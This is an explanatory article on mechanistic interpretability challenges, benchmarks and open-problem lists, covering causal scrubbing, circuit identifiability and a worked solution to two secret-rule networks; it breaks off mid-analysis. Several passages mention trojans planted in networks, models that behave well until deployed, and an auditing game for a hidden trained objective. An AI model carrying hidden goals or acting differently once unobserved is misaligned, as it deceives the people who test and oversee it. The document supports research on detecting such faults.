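# Community challenges and open-problem lists in mechanistic interpretability

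## What the challenges and lists are for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs from its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Engineers write the training procedure but not the program it produces, and nobody can simply read that program off the weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary.

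Much of the interest comes from people worried about AI safety. A model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and testers who see only its answers may have no way to tell. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and people's understanding of how they do it. The survey leaves open whether present methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

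Challenges and open-problem lists have helped direct mechanistic interpretability research toward particular problems. In a challenge, someone publishes one or more networks along with a question about their internals, and outside solvers try to answer it. An open-problem list is a curated, public collection of research questions that others may take up. Without challenges and lists, researchers in this field mostly choose their own questions and often judge their own answers.

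### The parts of a network

A neuron in a neural network is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the outputs of earlier layers.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It then updates these vectors through a stack of alternating attention and MLP layers until it can predict the next token. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of ordinary neurons and processes each token separately.

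The residual stream is the running total at each token: its starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Call the starting vector x₀, and suppose that block k of the network adds aₖ through its attention heads and mₖ through its neurons. After n blocks the stream is then

x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Because this is a plain sum, a researcher can examine what one head added to it, although what later layers add also depends on that head's output.

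An example adapted from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how the parts work. A transformer must predict the verb in a sentence about a scared, winged creature. Suppose one attention head specialises in adjectives. It matches "creature" with "scared" and "winged" and adds information from both to the residual stream at "creature". This makes verbs such as "fly" and "dart" more likely, and "stroll" and "debate" less likely.

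A researcher who suspects that this head does the job can test the idea by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the activations and looking at what changes. She replaces the head's output with zeros and runs the model on the sentence again. If "fly" becomes much less likely, the head mattered. If little changes, the suspicion may be wrong, or another part of the network may have compensated. Researchers have seen later heads compensate for a deleted one in GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

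Single neurons are harder to read than the imaginary head because many of them respond to unrelated inputs. Such neurons are usually called "polysemantic", as in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). A sparse autoencoder, which tries to remedy this, is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of a very large number. At "creature", the raw activations are hundreds of numbers that all differ a little from zero, and the researcher would hope to find one active feature for wings and another for fear instead.

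Both methods need white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses this term to cover access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to train it further. Someone with black-box access can only choose inputs and study outputs. In the example, they could swap "winged" for "sleepy" and watch the verb change, but could not tell which head carried the information.

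### The missing answer key

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and check whether the proposal is true. Checking is hard because an ordinary trained network has no known correct explanation to compare the proposal against, so a researcher can only test the proposal's consequences. The researcher has usually also chosen the network, the task and the test, so a success may show that the method works, or only that the case was easy.

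In early work on transformers, for example, Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers with MLPs throughout. They wrote that starting with the simplest models had proved most fruitful and that they had had much less success with MLPs, and they called the omission a major weakness. This is a sensible way to begin a science, but their results could not show how well the same methods would work on a network that someone else had chosen.

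In a challenge, the solver doesn't make that choice. The setter has also usually put something into the network on purpose, and can check answers against this ground truth (what the setter knows is there).

### The argument against cherry-picking

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made the case for challenges in early 2023, in a series of critical essays on the field. He objected to what he called "streetlight" interpretability, after the man who looks for his lost keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. He returned to the argument a few months later in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The argument has several premises, some stronger than others.

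Interpretability tools are meant to help find failures that are hard to detect from a model's behaviour. A model may carry a trojan, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, or it may act well until it detects that its developers have released it. Casper argues that developers would almost never find such faults with black-box access alone, so he counts mechanistic interpretability among the possible remedies. Nobody will have selected these faults for being easy to interpret, so a method that works only on convenient cases would fail where people need it.

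His next premise is that much of the published progress had come from models and tasks that researchers picked themselves. A large network contains a huge number of neurons and possible subnetworks. A researcher who looks through many of them and reports the tidiest will have a tidy result whether or not the method works in general, much as someone who runs a hundred statistical tests will find a few that look significant. Researchers seldom explained why they chose one task over another, and he saw little that made the tasks especially relevant to safety.

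He also objected that the tasks were toys. A person can guess several ways to add two numbers before examining a network that does it, and then only has to look for one of them. In practice, people use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the program in advance. In his view, the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, and toy tasks let researchers skip it. They also hide how much work interpretation takes, because an expert can spend weeks on a tiny model but not on every part of a large one.

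The last premise is Casper's claim that, after roughly six years of attention from the AI safety community, the field had no big wins and hardly any tools that were competitive for engineers working on real problems. He concluded that researchers should test their methods on problems they had not helped choose.

It is nearly self-evident that selection can make a method look better than it is. How much this had happened by 2023 is less certain, because he based his criticism on his reading of a limited set of papers, and he granted that many of them made a fairly compelling case for the mechanisms they described. The complaint about scale is now partly out of date. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. This does not establish that those features amount to understanding, and they also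 note recent calls for interpretability claims that other people can reproduce and could, in principle, prove false.

A challenge addresses the complaint about cherry-picking, but not the separate complaint about toy problems. Casper described his own two challenges, which used small networks trained on labelling rules he kept secret, as "completely toy". He wanted future challenges to avoid toy problems.

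### The defence of toy problems

A commenter under Casper's retrospective thought that this went too far. The commenter argued that toy problems are open to more people and easier to retry, and that they isolate one part of a difficulty, so researchers can make progress without solving several subproblems at once. New methods seldom perform well enough at first to justify large resources, and a standard set of small problems would help identify the methods that deserve more. Researchers could discard solutions that do not scale. The commenter objected only to the suggestion that future challenges should contain no toy problems, and did not ask for the field to work on nothing else.

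Casper answered that toy problems, cherry-picking and a lack of scalability had helped keep the field relatively unproductive. When others pointed out that scientists have often reached theories of real things by studying simplified ones, he replied that toy problems in interpretability are easier for a special reason, because a human can think up the answer, and that this advantage disappears in large models. He added that toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend towards it.

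There is, however, at least one good example of a finding carrying over from small networks to large ones. Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads" in their two-layer models. These attention heads search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. The researchers reported that the idea stayed at least partly relevant in much larger models, though they were still a very long way from fully reverse engineering those models. The example doesn't show that the procedure that produced the finding will carry over too.

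The value of toy problems depends largely on whether the difficulties of understanding a large network can be studied one at a time in small networks. This seems plausible for some difficulties, such as the way networks pack several features into the same neurons. It seems less plausible for finding hypotheses, which may become hard precisely because all the difficulties are present at once. Toy problems are probably most useful as a filter. If a method cannot recover a simple answer that the setter already knows, there is little reason to try it on a larger network, and success only justifies a harder test.

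### Challenges, benchmarks, prizes and lists

People use these terms loosely, and a single event can fit two of them. The categories differ in who picks the problem, whether anyone knows the answer, and who judges.

| | Who picks the problem | Is the answer known? | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The setter | Usually, to the setter alone | The setter, against the ground truth and the quality of the argument |
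| Benchmark | The builders, who fix one set of tasks for everybody | Known, or replaced by an agreed measure | A scoring program |
| Prize | The sponsor, who names a goal and a sum | Often to nobody | The sponsor or a panel |
| Open-problem list | A curator proposes, and each reader chooses | To nobody | No one in particular |

Benchmarks are built to compare methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks that span four tasks and five models, so that new methods are scored in the same way as old ones. Casper credits benchmarks with much of the engineering progress in vision and language, but warns against overfitting to them. Challenges leave much more room for discretion than benchmark scores do. Casper accepted a solution to a challenge about one of his networks even though it did not contain what he had asked for, because he found the explanation thorough and illuminating.

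Any of these can include prize money. Casper's challenges had a pool of $1,500, which went to charity, but they would still have been challenges without it. A pure prize differs because the sponsor may describe a result that nobody yet knows how to achieve, and must then decide whether an entry has achieved it.

A list of open problems can steer attention, especially that of newcomers, but it cannot by itself show that a method works. Unlike a challenge, it has no set point at which results are judged. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a public table of problems that the researcher Neel Nanda collected (separate from the review with the same title), has columns for existing work, for people currently working on a problem and for whether they want help, but none for a verdict.

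### The main cases in order

- **December 2022:** Nanda begins to publish a list of 200 open problems, aimed mainly at newcomers.
- **February 2023:** Casper poses his two networks with secret labelling rules.
- **Later in 2023:** Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solve both, one of them with reservations on Casper's part, and Casper announces a contest to find trojans in image classifiers.
- **2024:** Entrants compete to expose planted trojans at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.
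- **January 2025:** Sharkey and colleagues release their review of open problems, with contributors from many laboratories and universities.
- **March 2025:** Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, report an auditing game in which teams search a language model for a hidden objective, a goal trained into it that it does not disclose.
- **April 2025:** Mueller and colleagues release their benchmark.
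- **November 2025:** *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) records the results of a public contest on that benchmark, with three teams and eight methods in the track on locating circuits, the parts of a network that drive a behaviour.
- **Early 2026:** The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, publishes AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks, and asks for estimates of their accuracy deduced from the weights.
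- **2026:** Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small networks to reverse-engineer month by month, with a summer break until September.
- **Late 2026:** Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating the field's claims.

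## Designing a challenge and judging an answer

A challenge setter first decides how to put something into a network for others to find. Controlling the network's computation more directly usually makes the ground truth more certain, but it also makes the network less like a normally trained one.

### Putting the answer into the network

The simplest way to design a challenge is to write a labelling function, label a dataset with it and train a network on the labels, as Casper did for both of his challenges. Ordinary training produces all the weights, so the network is as natural as a small network can be. But the designer knows only the rule behind the labels. Many different computations can produce the same labels, and the network may have learned only an approximation of the rule, as seems to have happened with Casper's transformer.

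A setter who knows what a network computes may still not know how it does so. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the smallest set of units that carried the answer, the researchers replaced a set's activations with those from another input and counted how often the output followed. At a required success rate of 90%, the smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

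At the other extreme, the setter can write the weights without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each token's value separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that picks out certain tokens and averages their values becomes an attention head.

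One of their programs computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers over the tokens up to and including the current one. For the input "xacx", the MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 and the attention head outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler builds such a network by drawing the program as a graph, working out every value that each operation can produce, and translating each operation into a block. It then arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after those it depends on, and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.

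The ground truth is exact because the setter wrote it. But compiled networks are very odd. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share a direction, whereas trained networks often pack many features into the same space. Lindner and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. It seemed to have switched to a different encoding of each token's target position, so the program no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

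Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks to follow a known circuit. They started from a model whose workings they knew, usually one compiled with Tracr, and matched each of its parts to a part of a new network. During training, they ran both models on one input but replaced the values of a matched pair of parts with the values each takes on a second input. They penalised the new network whenever the two outputs differed.

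An earlier version of this procedure never overwrote the parts of the new network that had no counterpart in the known model, so the network could use those parts to compute some of its output. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by overwriting those parts too and penalising any change in the output. Their collection contains 86 models, 85 of which follow compiled programs. The other follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

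The weights of these models are distributed much like those of ordinary networks, and the ground truth is good, though slightly less certain than in a compiled model. The unmatched parts had almost no effect when the researchers replaced their activations with averages or with activations from other inputs, but setting some of them to zero did have an effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The setter also knows what each attention head or MLP layer contributes, but not how it works inside. The models are very small, and each runs a single algorithm.

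A setter can instead take a realistic network and add one behaviour to it. With a trojan, the setter knows the trigger and the output it should cause, and can easily confirm that the trigger works, but doesn't know which weights produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning a language model, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, gives the most realistic network and probably the least certain answer. The setter knows what the examples are meant to teach, but the model may have learned a narrower behaviour that fits the same examples. The setter should therefore show that the model has the intended tendency before asking anyone to find it.

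### What to give away

Solvers need the weights to look inside a network, but the weights also let them run it as often as they like, so they can treat any white-box challenge as a black-box one. For example, a network that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and outputs yes or no has only 10,000 possible inputs. A solver can run all of them, plot the results and perhaps read a simple rule off the plot.

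Honest solvers can use data to see what normal inputs look like and to run the many tests of an explanation that require inputs. But labelled data also lets a solver guess the rule from examples and ignore the network. Withholding the labels is only a limited safeguard, because the solver can run the network on the data and use its outputs as labels, which will be correct except where the network makes mistakes.

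Hints are riskier. Casper regretted publishing one with his image classifier, because it let someone find the rule just by playing with the model.

For a trojan, the setter may reveal the target class, which is the class the trigger makes the network output. The solver can then use gradients to search for patterns that push the network towards that class, without learning how the network detects the trigger. Casper planned a contest in which solvers would get an image classifier and the target classes of four secret trojans, and could find the triggers by any means, "mechanistic interpretability or not". This would be a fair test of whether solvers can detect trojans, but revealing the target classes and allowing any method make it a poor test of whether they understand the network.

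A setter who wants to test understanding should probably ask a colleague to attempt the challenge with only black-box access before publishing it. If the colleague succeeds, a solver's correct answer will provide little evidence about interpretability.

### What counts as an answer

The labelling function is the easiest answer to check because the setter already knows it. However, a solver may guess it, or may be unable to recover it because the network never learned it. A mechanistic explanation is closer to what the field wants, but a setter who trained the network on a secret rule has no known mechanism to compare it with. The judge then has to assess the solver's evidence, as Casper did when he accepted a mechanism in place of the rule he had asked for.

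The other option is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Casper distinguishes three kinds of test along these lines:

- **Novel predictions.** The solver predicts how the network will handle interesting new inputs. Finding the trigger of a trojan is one example.
- **Control by editing.** The solver uses the explanation to change the network's weights in a chosen way, for instance to implant or remove a trojan.
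- **Replacement by a simpler program.** The solver discards the network and substitutes a reverse-engineered version that does the same job.

Imagine an image classifier with a trojan that makes it label any photograph containing a small green star as a frog. A solver who names the star passes the prediction test, possibly without knowing how the network works. To pass the editing test, the solver must change some weights so that the star no longer affects the label. The judge should then check that the classifier still recognises real frogs, because crude damage to the network could also disable the trojan. The replacement test would be impossible to pass here, because nobody can write a short program that recognises what is in a photograph. Replacement is the most demanding test of an explanation, but it suits small networks that run something like an algorithm.

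Some setters ask for a number instead, such as an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, and score the error.

When the answer is a circuit, a judge can also check whether it preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it is free of unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out these criteria, turns them into statistical tests, and applies the tests to six circuits from the literature.

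### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a more general test for mechanistic explanations. An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If part of a network only checks whether a number is greater than 3, swapping its activation on a 5 for its activation on an 8 should not hurt the network's performance. The tester makes all the permitted swaps at once and measures how well the network still performs.

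The solver has to supply a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that represents the interpretation, and a mapping from each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. The solver considers network nodes with no counterpart unimportant.

Redwood Research illustrates the procedure with a network that takes three numbers and answers true or false. Under the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D answers "true" if either check succeeds. The third number and a further part, C, don't matter. One run of the test could go like this:

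1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is "true".
2. Under the hypothesis, D has the value "true" on this input. Draw another input with the same value at D, say (8, 0, 4).
3. Rebuild D from its parts. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, say (4, 9, 1). For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, say (2, 1, 6). For C, draw any input at all.
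4. Repeat this one level down. A should need only its first number, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping its second number.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and compare its answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The parts of the network now process unrelated inputs, but every swap has preserved what matters under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be "true". The tester repeats the procedure with many reference inputs and averages the results.

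Redwood Research reports the score as the share of performance recovered. Let L be the loss (a measure of error) of the intact network, S its loss after scrubbing, and R the loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled. Then

score = (R − S) / (R − L)

A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm, and 0% means that the network did no better than it would if the answers were shuffled. The researchers tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The first was about which attention heads deliver the important information, and the other two were about how those heads compute it. The first claim scored 88% when combined with one of the other two and 84% when combined with the other. All three together scored 72%. In a two-layer language model, the usual simple account of induction heads recovered 35%, and an improved account with several additional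 pathways recovered 86%.

The method uses activations from other inputs because setting a part to zero tests a different claim. A part may supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, and deleting it will do damage even if it carries no relevant information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found such a case in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their activations from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

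### What a score leaves open

A vague explanation can score highly. A more specific explanation permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail, which is why the score fell to 72% when the researchers combined all their claims. A solver who treated the whole network as a single node would score 100% without explaining anything. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point with its "trivial interpretation", in which a circuit serves as its own interpretation. Judges should compare scores only between explanations that are similarly specific.

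Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the photographs with boats are exactly the ones with water, a boat detector and a water detector permit the same swaps. Some predictions may go untested because no available input has the right combination of properties.

Redwood Research also describes a subtler failure. A network may use a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong, along with other parts that suppress it. On inputs where the rule works, those parts only hurt performance. An explanation that omits them can make the rule look more effective than it is, and so appear complete. To expose such omissions, the researchers suggested letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the result most.

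Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later called its score the most reasonable measure of its kind "by a pretty large margin". But he thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation for a non-toy network, and that the method had not caught on partly because it makes explanations look bad. He wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations, and recommended judging work on model internals by its performance on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that people had used causal scrubbing on very small models with decent success.

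These views are compatible. Causal scrubbing seems well suited to small challenges, because a solver can realistically state a complete hypothesis. For a large model with a trojan or a hidden objective, a judge will probably learn more from a successful prediction or edit.

### Why several explanations can fit one network

Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation is the only possible one. XOR ("exclusive or"), for example, is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking "at least one" and "not both" and requiring both checks to succeed, or by checking "only A" and "only B" and requiring either to succeed.

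| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No black-box test can distinguish these two mechanisms, because they give the same output for every input. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether white-box tests can. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the field's own criteria.

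"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" examines a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. The network is small enough to list every possible circuit, and 85 of them still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is deleted. For each of these circuits, the paper lists, layer by layer, every assignment of logic gates to neurons that is consistent with the activations. The circuits have an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

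The researchers also worked in reverse, starting with a formula and looking for neurons that could carry its intermediate values. They required the formula and the network to give the same output every time matching values in both were replaced with values from another input. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements in total.

Some of these explanations are arguably the same one in different notation. In an example from the appendix, one formula has a neuron computing "not both" and another has the same neuron computing "both", but they differ only in which activation level counts as true. Other differences in the same network are harder to dismiss. The "at least one" check could be in either of two neurons, and only some of the valid formulas put an additional gate in the second layer.

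The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of a formula. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

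Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example that shows why. Two internal nodes each copy the input, and the output is true if either node is true. An explanation that contains only the first node reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that contains only the second. They are equally simple, and both are incomplete. A tester can rule out both by intervening on one node at a time. If the input is true and the tester sets the first node to false, the network still outputs "true" because of the second node, but the explanation with only the first node predicts "false". The same test on the second node rules out the other explanation, leaving only the one with both nodes.

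These are toy cases, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models could behave differently, but some evidence now suggests that they don't. Yavuz gave three language models questions that take two steps to answer, and replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the models rank the intermediate answer above the final one. In 17 of those cases, at least two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each produce the change.

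In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for the same simple copying task. The circuits differed in structure depending on how common the tokens were, and even between repeated runs on similar inputs, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. The choice of test also greatly affected the scores. Testing a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its selected parts, rather than only the selected ones, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

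*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

How much it matters that a rival explanation passes the same tests depends on the purpose of the challenge. It matters little if the solver only has to find a trojan's trigger and remove the trojan cleanly, but it is a serious objection if the solver claims to have found the way the network works.

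### A checklist for setters and judges

Before publishing, a setter should:

- write down what is certain (the rule, the circuit, the trigger or only the training examples), and confirm that the network learned it;
- have someone try the challenge with black-box access, with all the hints included;
- state which kind of answer wins, and what happens if a solver shows that the network doesn't contain it;
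- fix the level of detail, such as heads, neurons or connections, and the method of ablation;
- hold back some inputs on which the obvious rival explanations disagree.

On receiving an answer, a judge should:

- run the same test on random parts of the network and on at least one rival explanation;
- swap in activations from other inputs before trusting a result that depends on zeroing;
- intervene on parts that the solver left out as well as on those included;
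- test an edited network on ordinary inputs too;
- repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings, and credit only the claims that survive.

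## Solving one: two networks with secret labelling rules

In February 2023 Casper published two small trained networks and invited anyone to recover the labelling rule behind each. One network sorted images into two classes, and the other sorted pairs of numbers. He had invented both rules and had tried not to make them too simple. Neither network had learned its rule perfectly, which he intended because the networks that engineers work with seldom learn a neat program either.

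| | Image network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A handwritten digit | Two whole numbers from 0 to 112 |
| Output | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Accuracy on unseen inputs | 95.58% | 97.27% |
| Main hints | A picture of a "1", and the information that one sentence could state the rule | A plot of the correct answers and the network's answers for every pair |

A winning entry needed both the labelling function and a mechanistic explanation with evidence for it. Solvers could use any tool, and could guess the function before looking for the mechanism. Casper and Nanda promised $750 for each challenge to a charity of the first solver's choice.

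Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked on both networks at a hackathon. They called themselves "somewhat experienced" and needed about 24 working hours to reach the basic solution to each challenge. Heimersheim then spent a couple more days on tests and the write-up. Several other people told Casper that they had got stuck, and he had expected both challenges to remain unsolved for longer.

### Reading the image network

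The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The network's second-to-last layer had 200 neurons, and the last layer combined their activations into a score for class 0 and a score for class 1. The higher score determines the class, so only the difference matters. For each neuron, the solvers subtracted its weight for class 0 from its weight for class 1 to see which way it pushed the answer. Every neuron with a significant effect pushed towards class 1. This suggested that the network detected certain patterns and put every image without them in class 0.

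Each image produces 200 activations, which is too many to plot. The solvers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two directions captured around 90% of the variation, and the images formed a V when plotted along them. Class 0 images were at the corner and class 1 images were along the two arms, which suggested that an image could belong to class 1 in two separate ways.

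To learn what the arms stood for, the solvers generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible. Most of the important neurons responded either to a shape like a "1" or to the same shape with light and dark swapped. Each group accounted for a different arm.

Casper's hint was a picture of a "1". When they added it to the plot, it was the furthest point along one arm. The furthest image on the second arm was a "0", which didn't help. Eventually they tried the inverse of the hint picture, and it matched the direction of the second arm perfectly.

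They still needed an exact rule, and found one by trying different measures of similarity. Call the hint picture t and the image to be classified x. For each pixel, multiply the brightness of x by t − ½, then add up the results:

s = Σ x(t − ½)

Bright pixels raise s if they are inside the "1" and lower it if they are outside. Images with a very high or very low s belong to class 1, and the rest to class 0. Of the 60,000 images, about 17,000 were in the high group, 14,000 in the low group and 29,000 in the middle. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Because the network got more than 4% of its test images wrong, the solvers did not expect any simple rule to do much better.

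### Why their rule matches Casper's

Casper confirmed the answer, although he had written the rule differently. He had used the L1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel differences) between an image and the hint picture. A small or large distance gave class 1, and a medium distance gave class 0.

Some algebra shows that these are the same rule. Suppose that every pixel of t is either 0 or 1 and every pixel of x is between 0 and 1. Where t is 0, the difference |x − t| is x. Where t is 1, it is 1 − x. One formula covers both cases:

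|x − t| = t − 2x(t − ½)

Adding up all the pixels gives

Σ|x − t| = Σt − 2·Σx(t − ½) = Σt − 2s

The term Σt is the number of white pixels in the hint picture and is the same for every image. The distance is therefore a constant minus 2s, so it falls as s rises. The middle band is the same under both rules.

For a three-pixel picture t = (0, 1, 0) and an image x = (0.2, 0.9, 0), the L1 distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. The solvers' measure is s = −0.1 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.35, and 1 − 2 × 0.35 is also 0.3.

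The match isn't exact for a real digit, because its strokes have grey pixels along their edges. Where t is ½, the solvers' rule ignores the image, but the L1 distance still includes the difference between the image and t. The grey pixels form only a thin outline, so they should rarely change the class.

The algebra also explains why the network had detectors for the inverse even though Casper's rule uses only one picture. The inverse is the image furthest from that picture, so detecting a large distance amounts to detecting the inverse.

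### Testing the detectors

The solvers claimed that 48 of the 200 neurons detected the "1", 31 detected its inverse and 121 did nothing useful. They first tested this by setting the detectors' activations to zero, which should have stopped the network from finding anything. Instead, zeroing the inverse detectors moved almost every image into class 1.

The cause was the neurons' resting level. When an inverse detector found nothing, its activation was below zero, so setting it to zero raised it and had an effect similar to a detection. The solvers fixed this by replacing each activation with that neuron's lowest value in the dataset. The results then matched their predictions. On images closer to the inverse, removing the 31 inverse detectors reduced performance to chance, and removing the 48 detectors for the "1" had hardly any effect. On images closer to the "1", the pattern was reversed.

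They then applied causal scrubbing, and the rules for the swaps followed from their claims:

- A useless neuron could take its activation from any image.
- A detector that should be inactive could take its activation from any other image on which it should be inactive.
- A detector that should be active could take its activation only from an image with a similar s.

With all these swaps made at once, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. The figure fell below 93% only when the solvers allowed the similarity scores to differ by more than 1%.

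This figure is the percentage of labels that stayed the same. Because the two classes are nearly equal in size, random answers would have kept about half of them. On a scale where 50% counts as zero and 100% as a full score, the result is roughly 87%. That is strong for this kind of test, though the explanation fails for about 6% of labels. Casper considered the causal scrubbing the most compelling evidence in the solution and called the outcome a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

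### The hint that leaked

Casper came to regret one of the hints, the picture of the "1". He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

He is probably right about most of their solution. They had seen the two kinds of neuron before they plotted the hint, and they could have found the picture by looking at the most extreme image on its arm. But the most extreme image on the other arm was misleading, and without a hint they would have had no particular reason to think the rule compared every image with a single picture.

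The leak weakens the evidence that interpretability tools can recover a rule from scratch, because Casper had argued that finding the right hypothesis is the hard part, and his hint supplied some of it. The evidence for the mechanism is unaffected, since the ablations and swaps test the network regardless of how the solvers reached their hypothesis.

### The transformer's secret rule

The transformer received three tokens: a number x, a number y and a third token that was always the same. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, and Casper trained the network on half of them. Its single layer had eight attention heads followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly, making about 180 mistakes.

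Casper's retrospective gives the secret rule as a short piece of Python code. It works like this:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3 to z.
3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
4. Calculate x to the power of 1.5, drop the decimals and divide by 8. Add the remainder to z, then subtract 5.
5. If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5.
6. Answer 0 if z is below zero, and 1 otherwise.

Arrange the answers in a grid with a row for each x and a column for each y. The labels within a row change at most twice, at cutoffs that come from the three inequalities. But the remainder in step 4 jumps about from one x to the next, so neighbouring rows can look quite different. Four rows from the middle of the grid show this:

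| x | Remainder in step 4 | Labels along the row |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 3 | 1 up to y = 57, 0 from 58 to 61, 1 from 62 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 up to y = 64, 1 from 65 |
| 41 | 6 | 0 up to y = 61, 1 from 62 |
| 42 | 0 | 0 up to y = 62, 1 from 63 to 77, 0 from 78 |

Casper had published a plot of the whole grid, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn still did not find the rule. They concluded that nobody could recover it from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

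### Two filters joined by AND

They looked first at the attention heads, which have to carry the information about x and y to the third token, where the network produces its answer. They saw no obvious pattern in how strongly each head attended to each number. So they fixed every head's attention at its average over the dataset, and the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs. They treated the variation in attention as mostly noise and concentrated on the simplified network.

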